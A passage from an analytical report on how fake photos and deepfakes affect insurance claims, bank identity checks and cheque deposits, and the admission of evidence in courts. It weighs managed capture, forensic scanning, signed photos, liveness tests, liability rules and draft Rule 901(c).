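In this example, which uses invented figures, an insurer receives 100,000 photo claims a year, averaging $3,000 each, and 2% of them rely on fake photos. Paying all 2,000 of those claims would cost it $6 million.

Managed capture costs $5 a claim and stops half the fakes, but some honest claimants cannot finish the session. Suppose that 1% of honest claimants have this problem and that each one costs the insurer $200, because it has to phone them or send an adjuster. Forensic scanning costs $1 a claim and stops 30% of the fakes.

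| | Managed capture | Forensic scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes stopped | 1,000 | 600 |
| Payments avoided | $3.0 million | $1.8 million |
| Cost of the service | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of honest claimants who fail to finish | $196,000 | Not applicable |
| **Net saving** | **$2.3 million** | **$1.7 million** |

In general, the net saving per claim is

*fqL* − *c* − (1 − *f*)*hk*

where *f* is the share of claims that are fake, *q* the share of fakes that the remedy stops, *L* the average payment, *c* the cost of the service per claim, *h* the share of honest claimants it obstructs and *k* the cost of each one. Managed capture saves 30 − 5 − 1.96, or about $23 a claim, and scanning saves 18 − 1, or $17.

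Managed capture saves more here because fakes are common. If only 1% of claims were fake, the two remedies would save about the same amount, roughly $8 a claim. At 0.5%, scanning would save $3.50 a claim and managed capture only about 50 cents. Insurers detect fraud of all kinds in between 1% and 5% of claims, if Wood's figures for Australia and Britain are right, and only some of those cases involve a fake photo. The true rate of fakes could easily be above or below the roughly 1% at which the better choice changes.

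The table also overstates the saving from scanning because it leaves out false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of honest claims, those 1,960 false alarms would cost $392,000 at $200 each and reduce the saving to $1.3 million. If it wrongly flagged about 9%, scanning would save nothing.

Using both scanning and managed capture would save more than using either alone, but less than the sum of their separate savings. If scanning stopped 600 fakes and managed capture then caught half of the other 1,400, managed capture would avoid a further $2.1 million in payments at the same cost of about $0.7 million. The real gain would probably be smaller, since people who send photos that a scanner can recognise are also likely to be the ones guided capture would stop.

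An insurer could also do nothing and charge everyone more. Davison (2026) writes in *A new fraud threat for insurers* that insurers price some fraud into the product and try to prevent the biggest cases without alienating trusted customers. In the illustration, if one policyholder in ten makes a claim each year, the whole $6 million adds $6 to each premium, which few customers would notice. In Verisk's survey, 55% of the insurers with the most claims expected media fraud to raise premiums. Competition limits this somewhat, because an insurer that cut its fraud losses could charge less than its rivals, but fire insurers tolerated high losses for decades.

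### Why a few signing phones save almost nothing

Now suppose the insurer uses neither remedy. It still accepts every photo but checks Content Credentials where they exist, and 10% of claimants have phones that sign each picture automatically.

The 9,800 honest claimants with signing phones send signed photos, and the other 88,200 send unsigned ones. Almost all of the 2,000 forgers send unsigned photos too, and the insurer pays them. It catches only careless forgers. About 200 forgers own a signing phone, and a few might edit a signed photo in a program that records the edit, then forget to remove the record. If ten did that, the insurer would save $30,000 of a $6 million loss.

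The insurer could refuse unsigned photos, but it would then have to handle the claims of 88,200 honest people another way. At $200 each, that would cost $17.6 million, almost three times the total loss to fakes.

Signed photos are slightly more useful alongside managed capture. Excusing the 9,800 honest signers from the guided session would save the insurer $5 each, plus $200 for each of the 98 who would have failed to finish it. The total saving is $68,600, or $7 per signer. A larger reward for a signed claim would cost the insurer more than it saved, and $7 is too little to affect anyone's choice of phone. If the insurer excused signers, some forgers would buy a signing phone and photograph a screen.

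If 90% of phones signed their photos, only 9,800 honest claimants would send unsigned ones. With the 2,000 forgers included, about one unsigned photo in six would be fake. The insurer could send capture links to only those 11,800 people, for $59,000. Signing helps insurers once most phones do it, but the first 10% of phones benefit them very little, just as the first chip cards were of little use where shops had only magnetic-stripe readers.

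### Honest claimants whom the insurer doubts

As people hear more about fake photos, real ones become easier to doubt. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the British claims firm Woodgate & Clark, has raised this concern (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). In Verisk's survey, 36% of consumers listed having a legitimate claim denied because of a mistaken flag among their top concerns, second only to higher premiums for honest customers (42%). About as many people worried about mistaken flags as were willing to make a small edit themselves.

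Some of those edits may cause the flags. If a driver brightens a photo to make a dent visible, a scanner that looks for changed pixels may flag it. More than half of the professionals thought that at least half of the policyholders who alter claim photos or documents don't realise this may count as fraud. Insurers can prevent some of this by telling customers in advance not to edit their photos.

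Guided capture puts different people at a disadvantage. An old phone may not run the app, and a claimant may have no reception, poor eyesight or little experience with smartphones. Someone claiming for a smashed phone may have no other camera. An insurer that treated every unfinished session as fraud and refused the claim would turn away honest people along with any forgers who gave up after receiving the link. In the illustration, 980 honest people fail to finish and managed capture stops 1,000 forgers. Even if all of those forgers gave up halfway, almost half of the refusals would be wrong.

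A wrong accusation of fraud can be serious, because many American property policies let the insurer void the whole policy if the customer intentionally misrepresented a material fact. Debevoise notes that state laws often require insurers to report fraud as well. The firm adds that insurers must prove a deception was intentional and not a mistake or an aggressive estimate. A customer with a partly genuine loss may sue for bad faith, and regulators may investigate if an insurer's controls keep flagging honest people. When the proof is not definitive, insurers therefore often pay the undisputed part of a claim and refuse only the inflated part.

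Most American states have adopted some version of a model law that treats refusing to pay a claim without a reasonable investigation as an unfair practice. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. An insurer that rejected a claim solely on a detector's score would have a weak defence under either rule. Its defence would be weaker still if it relied only on a missing signature while most phones do not sign images.

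When a scanner flags a photo of a dented door, asking for more evidence is usually fairer than refusing the claim. The insurer can send the driver a capture link to photograph the car again. This costs a few dollars and lets her clear herself if the damage is still there.

Often customers can no longer photograph what they lost by the time an insurer's link arrives. A family with a flooded kitchen will already have pumped out the water and thrown away the ruined carpet, and they should, because the damage gets worse if they wait. A stolen bicycle cannot be photographed after the theft. In these cases the best evidence is a picture taken before the claim, which managed capture cannot supply. If the family's phone had signed a picture of the flood and obtained a time-stamp, the insurer would have good reason to believe that the carpet was under water that night. Open signing would help these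 customers more than it would help their insurer, though few people think about a future insurance claim when they choose a phone.

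## Banks: remote identity checks and deposits by photo

A bank's customers are usually opening an account, paying in a cheque or asking for a loan, so it can ask for a new picture and choose the app that takes it, whereas an insurer often needs a picture taken before the customer got in touch, such as one of a flooded kitchen. Cheques are the best place to start, because since 2018 American banks have had a rule about which of them pays when a photographed cheque causes a loss.

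### Paying in the same cheque twice

Suppose the insurer settles the claim for the dented door with a cheque for $1,200. The driver photographs both sides of the cheque with her bank's app and sends the pictures, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Mobile remote deposit capture* describes. Her bank, Bank A, forwards the image to the insurer's bank, which pays, but the driver still has the paper cheque.

Some months later she pays the cheque in at Bank B, by mistake or on purpose. Bank B lets her withdraw the money before the insurer's bank returns the cheque as already paid. If Bank B can't recover the money from her, it loses $1,200 because Bank A let her keep the paper cheque.

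The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, proposed in 2014 to make Bank A cover this loss. It adopted the rule in *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (2017), which amended Regulation CC, the federal rules on collecting cheques. Since 1 July 2018, Bank A has had a duty to compensate Bank B, called an indemnity, if Bank A accepted an image instead of the paper, received payment for it and never had it returned unpaid.

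Of the 30 commenters who addressed the proposal, 22 opposed it, most of them because they feared that small banks would stop offering photo deposits. Six supported it because they thought Bank A is best placed to control what its own customer does with the paper. The Federal Reserve agreed with the six, except that Bank B has no claim if the cheque it accepted already bore a note such as "for mobile deposit only". The official commentary, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Sec. 229.34*, covers the main cases. In each one, Bank A has already collected on its photo and the customer can't repay.

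| What Bank B accepts | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The paper cheque, with no restrictive note | Bank A |
| The paper cheque, marked "for mobile deposit at Bank A only" | Bank B |
| A second photo of the cheque | Bank B |

Before the rule, Bank A lost nothing when a customer deposited the same cheque again elsewhere. Now it has a reason to choose its photo depositors carefully. In slides from 2022, The Clearing House, which runs payment systems for large banks, suggests looking at how long the customer has been with the bank, account activity and credit history, enforcing the restrictive note, and refusing some kinds of cheque. Banks can also pass the loss on by contract, and Kitada's *Amendments to a Deposit Account Agreement* advises them to consider strengthening the customer's duty to repay. Bank B has a reason to check the back of every cheque for the restrictive note.

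The cheapest safeguard against someone depositing a cheque by photo at Bank A and then on paper at Bank B is a handwritten note on the cheque marking it for photo deposit. If Bank A's app rejects any photo that doesn't show the note, the customer has to write it before the deposit goes through, and a teller at Bank B can see it. A cryptographic signature on the photo would not prevent this fraud, because the photo is a true picture of a real cheque.

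The rule depends on banks paying each other's claims, which makes it look weaker than the chip-card shift, where the networks could take money back through chargebacks. Bank B must first find out which bank took the photo, and the Federal Reserve left the banks to work that out. ICBA (2025), the trade association for American community banks, told regulators that large banks often reject its members' claims over fraudulent cheques even with substantial documentation, so the smaller banks absorb the loss. ICBA represents one side of these disputes, but its letter also describes large banks as accepting high volumes of photo deposits, so the practice has survived there.

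ICBA also complained that remote deposit makes altered cheques harder to catch, because often nobody can examine the paper. Signing the photo doesn't help with that either, because a criminal can wash the payee's name off a stolen cheque, write in another, and photograph the result with a secure camera. Many businesses already use a better safeguard called positive pay, in which they send their bank a list of the cheques they have issued and the bank queries any that don't match.

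### Cheques that never existed on paper

The 2017 amendments also cover cheque images that software created without a paper original, which the rule calls electronically-created items. The Federal Reserve accepted that a bank receiving such an image generally can't tell it from a photo of a real cheque. Each bank that passes the image along must therefore compensate the banks after it for losses that arise because there was no paper cheque, the account holder did not authorise the payment, or someone presented the item twice. Each bank can claim in turn from the one before it, until the loss reaches the bank that first accepted the image.

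This is about as close as American banking comes to a liability rule for fabricated pictures. Later banks can recover their money from the first bank whether or not they spot the fake, so they don't need a signature that travels with the image and shows whether a camera recorded a piece of paper. The first bank does have a reason to care, but it already controls the app that takes the picture. A clear liability rule can thus reduce the demand for signatures that outsiders can check.

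The cheque system is also an unattractive place for a large new investment. Americans wrote about 11 billion cheques in 2021, which made up roughly 5% of non-cash payments but 21% of their value, according to figures from a Federal Reserve governor in ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Federal Reserve was asking whether to cut back its cheque services or largely wind them down, according to the same article. Small banks have asked for more time to examine suspicious cheques. A bill introduced in June 2026 would allow longer holds on them and on suspicious wire transfers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026).

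### Fake customers

To open an account from home, a customer usually photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie or a short video. Software reads the name and date of birth, looks for signs of tampering and compares the face on the document with the face in the selfie. The face comparison used to stop thieves with stolen passports. Fraudsters can now use AI to alter a live video of themselves to match the passport photo, or to generate a licence and a matching face for someone who doesn't exist.

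A criminal can show the bank a false face in two ways. In a presentation attack, the criminal holds something such as a mask or a screen up to a real camera. In an injection attack, the criminal feeds the app a prepared video in place of the camera's footage. Injected video has none of the glare or visible pixels that can give away a screen.

On 13 November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert on deepfakes (FinCEN (2024)). Reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023. They most often involved "fraudulent identity documents to circumvent identity verification and authentication methods" (alert quoted in America's Credit Unions, *FinCEN issues alert on deepfakes targeting financial institutions*). Criminals used AI to open accounts and move stolen money through them, according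 to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN alert fraud schemes using generative artificial intelligence* (2024).

Like insurers' counts of detected fraud, these reports cover only what staff noticed. Later official sources are no more precise. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, based the deepfake part of its *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* on expert discussions in 2025, not on a count of cases. *FATF Publications*, from Singapore's Ministry of Law, summarises FATF's concern that deepfakes, once rare, can now defeat customer checks and biometric logins. The closest available figure is for all payment fraud other than on cards. American losses to such fraud rose 271% between 2020 and 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Agencies Request Comments on Ways to Address Check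 and Payment Fraud*, but most of the methods it covers need no fake picture.

Criminals can also commit fraud without AI. Prosecutors say a gang in the Bronx recruited homeless people and walked them into bank branches to open accounts (Pape, 2026, *How a $10M check-fraud ring in Bronx exploited the homeless*). The weak point was the staff at the counter, and no check on an image would have caught the fraud because the faces were real.

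### Liveness tests and device checks

FinTech Global's *FinCEN issues alert on deepfake fraud schemes targeting financial institutions* (2024) lists multi-factor authentication, live verification checks and specialist identity companies among the defences that FinCEN recommended. A live check, or liveness test, looks for evidence that a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. Some tests examine skin texture, reflections and depth in an ordinary selfie. Others ask the person to do something a criminal can't prepare for, such as turning their head in a random direction. Still others flash coloured light from the phone's screen and look for it on the face.

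A good face-swapping program can follow instructions too, so banks also check where the video came from. The phone's operating system can issue a signed statement that the request comes from a genuine copy of the bank's app on an unmodified phone. The bank's server checks this statement before accepting the pictures. The method resembles C2PA's signing, except that the statement goes only to the bank and covers the app instead of the image. An attack like Buchanan's on the phone's protections may defeat it too. Web pages can check less, so banks have a reason to steer applicants towards their apps.

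Banks buy most of these tools from specialist companies and need a way to compare them. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 describes how laboratories test liveness systems against presentation attacks. The laboratory measures both the share of attacks that the system accepts and the share of honest people it turns away, because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everybody. The test does not include injected video, which the European standards body CEN covered in a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. These standards do for identity checks some of what the UL label did for lamps, and they cover the failure that a signing camera is supposed to prevent.

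### Who pays when the customer is a fake

If a criminal takes out a loan under an invented name, the bank that accepted the fake identity loses its own money. But many criminals want an account only to receive money they steal from other people. Bank staff call this a mule account, and the bank that opened it may lose nothing while the victim or the victim's bank bears the whole loss. ICBA says that criminals often open the accounts used in cheque fraud at large banks, and its members are concerned about how little verification those banks do.

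American law protects a customer whose money moves without her permission. The Federal Reserve noted in 2017 that a bank should normally reimburse a customer for an unauthorised debit from a software-drawn cheque, under either Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, or state cheque law. If a caller with a cloned voice persuades her to send the money herself, Regulation E generally doesn't help because she authorised the payment, and she usually bears the loss.

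Britain has made banks pay for this second kind of fraud, known there as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund tricked customers up to £85,000 a claim, unless the customer was grossly negligent, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Previously, many banks followed a voluntary code under which the sending bank refunded many victims, but receiving banks generally paid nothing.

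The 50% share of refunds gave receiving banks a new reason to care who their customers are. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new account in every thousand receives £10,000 from victims who qualify for refunds. The receiving bank's half is £5,000, or £5 for each account it opens. A check that stops half of the accounts used for fraud would save that bank £2.50 per application, whereas under the old code it would have saved the bank nothing.

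### What British banks bought

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned to assess its own policy, drew on data from 23 banks and payment firms and interviews with many of them. After its chief executive led a review of fraud controls, one firm outside the old code added machine-learning models, a way to hold risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment", and its losses were about half what it had forecast. A firm that had followed the code said it would not have made major changes on mule accounts at that time without the rule.

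The value of fraud fell by about 21% from 2023, or £73 million a year. For every £1 million that people sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main instant payment system, losses to these scams fell from £181 to £116. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud before the rule cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Frontier Economics takes this as evidence that the rule worked, since the firms with the most to lose improved the most. Firms with unusually bad figures in 2023 might have improved anyway, and there was no unaffected group of banks to compare them with, but the interviews add to the evidence that the rule worked.

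Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all confirmed losses. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports the better-known figure of 88%, or £316 million since the rule began. That figure excludes losses the rule doesn't cover.

Some fraud seems to have moved to international payments, which the rule excludes, and to cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses on international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses to scams that sent money to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though crypto scams were already growing. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that the evaluation undercounts slow frauds, because victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. Frontier Economics counted only scams reported within six months and says it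 can't yet judge the slow ones.

The rule led firms to spend an estimated £31 million to £42 million more a year on detecting and preventing fraud. Most of the reported effort went into monitoring payments, profiling customers and accounts, and buying outside tools for the same purposes. Honest customers noticed the changes mainly when they made a payment, not when they opened an account. The evaluation's summary of what firms did does not mention signed photos.

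Banks had good reason to spend the money this way. Monitoring can catch an account that suddenly receives five large payments and is emptied within the hour, whether its owner is an invented person, a student who sold her login or someone a gang brought into a branch. A perfect selfie check would stop only the invented person. But the firms also faced a coordination failure. They told Frontier Economics that sharing fraud data in real time becomes valuable only once most firms take part, that smaller firms might pay more than they gain, and that efforts to make sharing compulsory had stalled.

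### Replacing the photographed passport

Banks can check a passport more reliably by reading its chip than by examining a photo of it. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's name and portrait, digitally signed by the country that issued it. A phone can read the chip and send the data to the bank, which checks the country's signature instead of judging from a picture whether the lettering looks right.

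A digital driving licence works similarly. The issuing authority signs the data and sends it to the owner's phone, which keeps a private key in secure hardware. When the owner applies for an account, the bank sends a fresh random number, and the phone signs it with that key to prove the licence was issued to that phone. The bank checks both signatures. A copied licence fails because it lacks the private key, and a generated one fails because the authority never signed it.

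US regulators have clarified that banks may use qualifying government-issued digital credentials to verify customers under existing rules, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF tightens risk based evaluations*. For the document half of an identity check, such a credential is much better than a photo signed by the camera, because its signature comes from the organisation that knows who the person is, while a camera's signature can confirm only what the camera recorded. Banks may still need a selfie to show that the credential belongs to the person holding the phone, so liveness tests and device checks remain useful.

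Applicants without a digital licence are the weak point. As long as a bank accepts photographed licences from them, a forger can claim not to have a digital one, just as card forgers fell back on the magnetic stripe. The bank can make this route slower by asking for a branch visit or limiting what a new account may receive.

### If a bank accepted photos signed by the phone

A bank could also let applicants send photos signed by their phones at capture. This approach is more promising than the record so far suggests. If the phone signs at the sensor, as Apple's Reference Image does, an injected picture has no valid signature, and the bank doesn't have to trust the rest of the phone as much. The check would work for someone applying through a web page, where device checks are weakest. A small bank could verify the signature with free software instead of paying an identity company for each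 applicant.

A bank could still be deceived by a photo signed at capture. A forged licence is as flat as a real one, so neither the signature on the photo nor a depth check would reveal the forgery. Depth does help with a selfie, but the bank also needs to know that the applicant took it for this application. A criminal could advertise a fake job, ask applicants for a signed selfie, and forward one to the bank with its signature intact.

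The bank can prevent this by sending a random number for the phone to include in the signature, as it does with a digital licence. But its app or web page then has to take part in the capture, which makes this managed capture, perhaps with a better camera. The need for the bank to take part is a more basic obstacle to open signing than the small number of signing phones, because it would remain even if every phone signed its photos. Customers are also unlikely to push for open signing, since most people open a bank account only a few times in their lives.

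Property photos give open signing its best chance in banking. Suppose a bank lends $300,000 on a house that looks worth $375,000 in the photos, but someone has used AI to remove a crack that cuts its value to $280,000. If the borrower stops paying, the bank is $20,000 short before any legal costs. A signature with a reliable time and place would show that the photo was unedited and taken at the right house. Lenders also often sell their loans, leaving the buyer to rely on photos it didn't commission. A signature that anyone can check would let the buyer verify those photos without trusting the first lender's records.

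Even here, the lender can usually choose who takes the pictures. It can require the valuer to use an app that saves photos in C2PA's open format, so that a later buyer of the loan can verify them. Lenders could therefore adopt the format while borrowers keep using cameras that don't sign photos. The exception is pictures the owner took years earlier, such as those of the foundations before the builders covered them. These could be authenticated only if the owner's ordinary phone had signed them when they were taken.

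## Courts: the rules for admitting photos, video and recordings

Lawsuits often depend on pictures taken before anyone expected a dispute. A bank or an insurer can usually ask for a new photo through its own app, but a lawyer has to work with whatever the client, a passer-by or a shop's security camera recorded at the time. Courts therefore have more use for photos signed by ordinary phones than banks or insurers do. But the rules of evidence give people little reason to want signed photos, because unsigned ones are usually just as easy to admit.

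### The low bar in Rule 901

In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers authentication in the legal sense. The party offering an item, called the proponent, has to produce only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the proponent says it is. Furman (2026) calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs that committee, which drafts changes to the rules.

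Under Rule 901 the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the photo is probably real. If she puts the chance at 30%, but a juror who trusted the witness could reasonably put it at 60%, the photo meets the rule and the jury decides whether it is real and how much weight to give it.

Suppose the driver with the dented door sues a delivery firm, saying that its van hit her car. A case this small would go to a state court, but most states have modelled their evidence rules on the federal ones. She testifies that she took the photo that morning and that it shows the dent as she saw it. This is normally enough to authenticate the photo, because federal Rule 901 lists testimony from a witness with knowledge as one way to do so. The side offering an image can also point to distinctive details in it, or show that the system that produced it gives accurate results, which is how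 footage from an unattended security camera is often admitted.

Her phone doesn't need to have signed the photo for her to show it to the jury. A signature could help her later, if the firm tells the jury that she faked the picture.

### Certificates instead of witnesses

Two additions to Rule 902, in force since December 2017, let a written certificate replace a live technical witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification, in practice a hash, confirms the copy. A qualified person signs the certificate, and the party offering the evidence must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

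With an unsigned photo, an examiner would copy the file from the driver's phone, compute the hashes of the original and the copy, and certify that they match. This shows that the exhibit is the same as the file on the phone, but not how the file got there. A picture that she had generated with AI and saved to the phone would also match.

With a signed photo, the examiner could also certify under Rule 902(13) that the phone signs pictures as it takes them and that this picture passed the signature check. The chain of matching hashes would then start when she took the photo, not when the examiner plugged in the phone. The chain would still be only as reliable as the phone's security, and it would not rule out that the photo was taken of a screen.

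| Situation | Unsigned photo | Signed photo |
|---|---|---|
| The driver testifies that she took it | Meets Rule 901 | Meets Rule 901 |
| Certificate under Rule 902(14) | Ties the exhibit to the file on the phone | Ties the exhibit to the file on the phone |
| Certificate under Rule 902(13) | Covers only the phone's ordinary records, such as metadata | Can also cover the signature made at capture |
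| Nobody can find the photographer | Needs other support, such as matching details | A certificate may be enough |

Signing makes the most difference in the last row. A passer-by may post a video of the collision and never reply to messages, so nobody can testify to filming it. But someone still has to provide the certificate. A company that runs managed capture can issue the same certificate in every case, but a phone maker has little reason to help with each customer's lawsuit, so a litigant would probably have to pay an independent examiner.

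A certificate establishes only authenticity. The other side can still object that the information is unreliable, according to the official note to Rule 902(13), which Furman quotes. The driver must still prove that the van made the dent.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has been considering since 2023 whether these rules can handle deepfakes. In November 2024 it agreed to draft a rule on deepfakes and a separate one, Rule 707, on AI output used in place of expert opinion, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, explains the deepfake draft in a memo published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

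The draft, Rule 901(c), has two steps.

1. An opponent who says that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Without it, the court makes no inquiry.
2. If the opponent does so, the court admits the item only if the proponent shows that it is "more likely than not authentic".

The draft's text puts the burden in the second step on the proponent. Furman's report at one point names the opponent instead, but this is a slip.

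In the first step, the opponent faces the same low standard that proponents face now. The second step moves the decision from the jury to the judge. In the earlier example, the judge thinks a photo has a 30% chance of being real, but a juror could reasonably think 60%. The current rule admits the photo. Under the draft, the judge would have to exclude it if the opponent had produced some evidence of fabrication.

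If the delivery firm argues only that anyone can fake a dent these days, its challenge fails at the first step. If its lawyer finds the same dent in an online picture of another car, the challenge passes, and the driver must then persuade the judge that her photo is genuine. The draft's official note says that testimony from a person with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough for this, because a deepfake can fool such a person too. That reasoning applies better to a mother who recognises her son's voice on a recording than to a driver who says she took the photo herself, because the judge would mostly be weighing the driver's honesty. A valid signature on the photo would support her account.

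The opponent might instead offer a forensic detector's score. If the detector had the same 5% error rates as the insurer's in the earlier example, and one disputed photo in ten were fake, about two in three flags would be correct, so a reasonable jury could rely on a flag. If fakes were as rare as they were among that insurer's claims, most flags would be wrong, and a judge who accepted any detector's score at the first step would make many honest people go through the second step.

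A litigant can also support an unsigned photo by letting an expert examine the phone. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose *Forbes* article Capra quotes, considers this the only method that consistently gives a reliable answer when someone seriously disputes a picture. A genuine photo is stored among thousands of others, and the phone's file records, location data and app logs match it. An insurer could not afford this examination for every $3,000 claim, but the parties to a large lawsuit often can. Courts may therefore need signatures least in the cases with the highest stakes, unless the phone is lost or belongs to a stranger.

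### How often judges meet the problem

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed trial-level judges, including bankruptcy judges. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the results. The 931 judges who replied were 45% of those invited. Only 15 of them said a litigant in one of their cases had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake.

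Ten of the 15 had met one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had met two, and four had met three or four. That makes 24 to 28 challenges, or about one for every 70 years of a judge's work. The true number may be lower. The researchers could trace only four of the cases. In one, the parties were arguing about a zoomed-in clip of a video already in evidence, and in another the expert's report on the alleged fake came too late for the court to consider it.

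The survey could also miss many fakes. It counted challenges, so it left out any fake that nobody questioned, and insurers' fraud figures have the same gap. The survey did not cover state courts, which hear most family, housing and small-claims cases. Judge Erica Yew of California told NBC News that she believed fake or altered AI evidence was much more common than public reports suggest, and that she knew of no central place where courts could record it.

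Of the judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% would require some initial showing from the challenger before looking into it. Of the 679 who described that showing, 42% wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35% would accept a reasoned argument. Only 3% would insist on an expert. Most judges would therefore require something like the draft's first step even without the draft, though many would ask for less.

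Among judges who had not experienced a challenge, 55% said the rules should be amended, compared with five of the 15 who had. Experience may have made those 15 more confident in the existing rules, but the group is too small to show it. Even if each of them had a 55% chance of supporting an amendment, five or fewer would do so about 8% of the time.

### Two fakes that reached a court

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. In 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in one of the plaintiffs' videos spoke in a monotone and that her mouth did not match her words. Another exhibit, which the plaintiffs did not dispute was genuine, showed the real woman. The judge concluded that two of the videos were deepfakes. The metadata of one listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but the plaintiffs' account required features found only on an iPhone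 15 or later. The judge dismissed the whole case as a sanction.

Capra describes the main fake as one of the worst ever, so the case is little evidence of how courts would handle a convincing one. Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them.

The second case came to light through the judges' survey. In *United States v. Hernandez*, in federal court in Texas, an informant pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after giving the government false audiovisual evidence that led a grand jury to indict an innocent person. Prosecutors later had that person's case dismissed without explaining why on the record, and the facts became public only at the informant's sentencing in January 2026.

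Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that the informant used AI. The case matters because the fake led to criminal charges without any court ruling on its authenticity. Rule 901 would not have helped at the grand jury stage, because the rules of evidence mostly do not apply there. The agents might have prevented this through managed capture, by giving the informant a recorder that signs its files and sends them straight to the government.

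### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people who want to dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In several of the cases Capra collected, a party claimed that evidence was fake with little or nothing to support the claim.

In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who had clashed with security staff at a Las Vegas casino said someone had inserted words he never spoke into the police and casino footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in one video. The police supplied a sworn statement from a systems administrator, the casino's owner supplied a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. Signed footage might have spared them much of this work, though the man could still have challenged the cameras' security.

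An Iowa appeal court dealt with a similar claim more quickly. The defendant in a sexual abuse case had argued that a video of the crime might be a deepfake but pointed to no evidence, and the court found no error in admitting the video. He had nevertheless made the same argument to the jury. The note to draft Rule 901(c) suggests that judges can stop such unsupported arguments, and cites a 2021 case in which a federal court in New York overturned a judgment because a defence lawyer had baselessly called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured".

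New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in February 2026. *Matter of M.S.* concerned videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. Furniture and other details in the videos matched the home, but the court held, by four votes to three, that these matches did not authenticate the videos. The majority reasoned that deepfakes usually borrow real details, and noted that someone who had possessed the videos had technical skills.

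Judge Singas, dissenting, preferred the approach of draft Rule 901(c), which would have required the challenger to first show some evidence of forgery. She feared that proponents would now need an expert whenever the other side said "deepfake". If the camera had digitally signed the videos when it recorded them, the signature would have addressed much of the majority's concern by showing whether anyone had changed them afterward. But nobody can add such a signature years later, when a case has begun.

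### The argument over a new rule

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, proposed their own version of Rule 901(c). Under their version, once an opponent showed that a jury could reasonably find an item to be fake, the court would admit it only if its value as proof outweighed its potential to prejudice the opponent. When the committee asked for comments on Rule 707, Grimm and Grossman were among those who urged it to act on deepfakes. The Innocence Project warned in its comment that someone could alter crime scene footage to place an innocent person at the scene.

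Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, would go further and have judges instead of juries decide authenticity. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she cited early studies suggesting that jurors cannot really detect deepfakes. Capra supports the draft's second step for similar reasons, noting that judges see such disputes repeatedly, while most jurors see one at most, and that judges already screen expert testimony in this way.

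Riana Pfefferkorn, then at Stanford, made the leading argument for leaving the rules alone in *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020). She argued that courts had already handled earlier ways of faking evidence under ordinary authentication rules and could do the same with deepfakes. Ed Cheng, a law professor, makes a related point in an essay that Capra quotes. He argues that people trust video because it used to be hard to fake, and that as faking gets easier, jurors will trust it less and pay more attention to who is presenting it, as they do with spoken testimony. Cheng accepts that jurors may make mistakes in the meantime, but says courts rely on cross-examination and experts to deal with other common errors, such as mistaken eyewitnesses.

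Capra replies that the meantime could be long, and that general distrust would not help a jury tell a real video from a fake one. He is right about the second point, but a tougher rule helps only if the judge can tell real from fake. Kolakowski caught an obvious fake and said she could not test the rest.

Neither side's main argument addresses another weakness in the draft. An opponent needs evidence of fabrication to reach the second step, and better fakes contain less of it. A man who never visited the place shown in a video may be able to prove he was elsewhere, but someone whose cloned voice makes a threat in an undated recording may only be able to deny it. The draft would protect that person less than it would protect the maker of a genuine recording from a baseless claim that it was fake.

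The evidence is therefore better for the first step than for the second. Most of the judges surveyed would already ask for an initial showing, but the New York decision suggests that some courts will not. A written rule would settle whether one is required.

### From Boston to November

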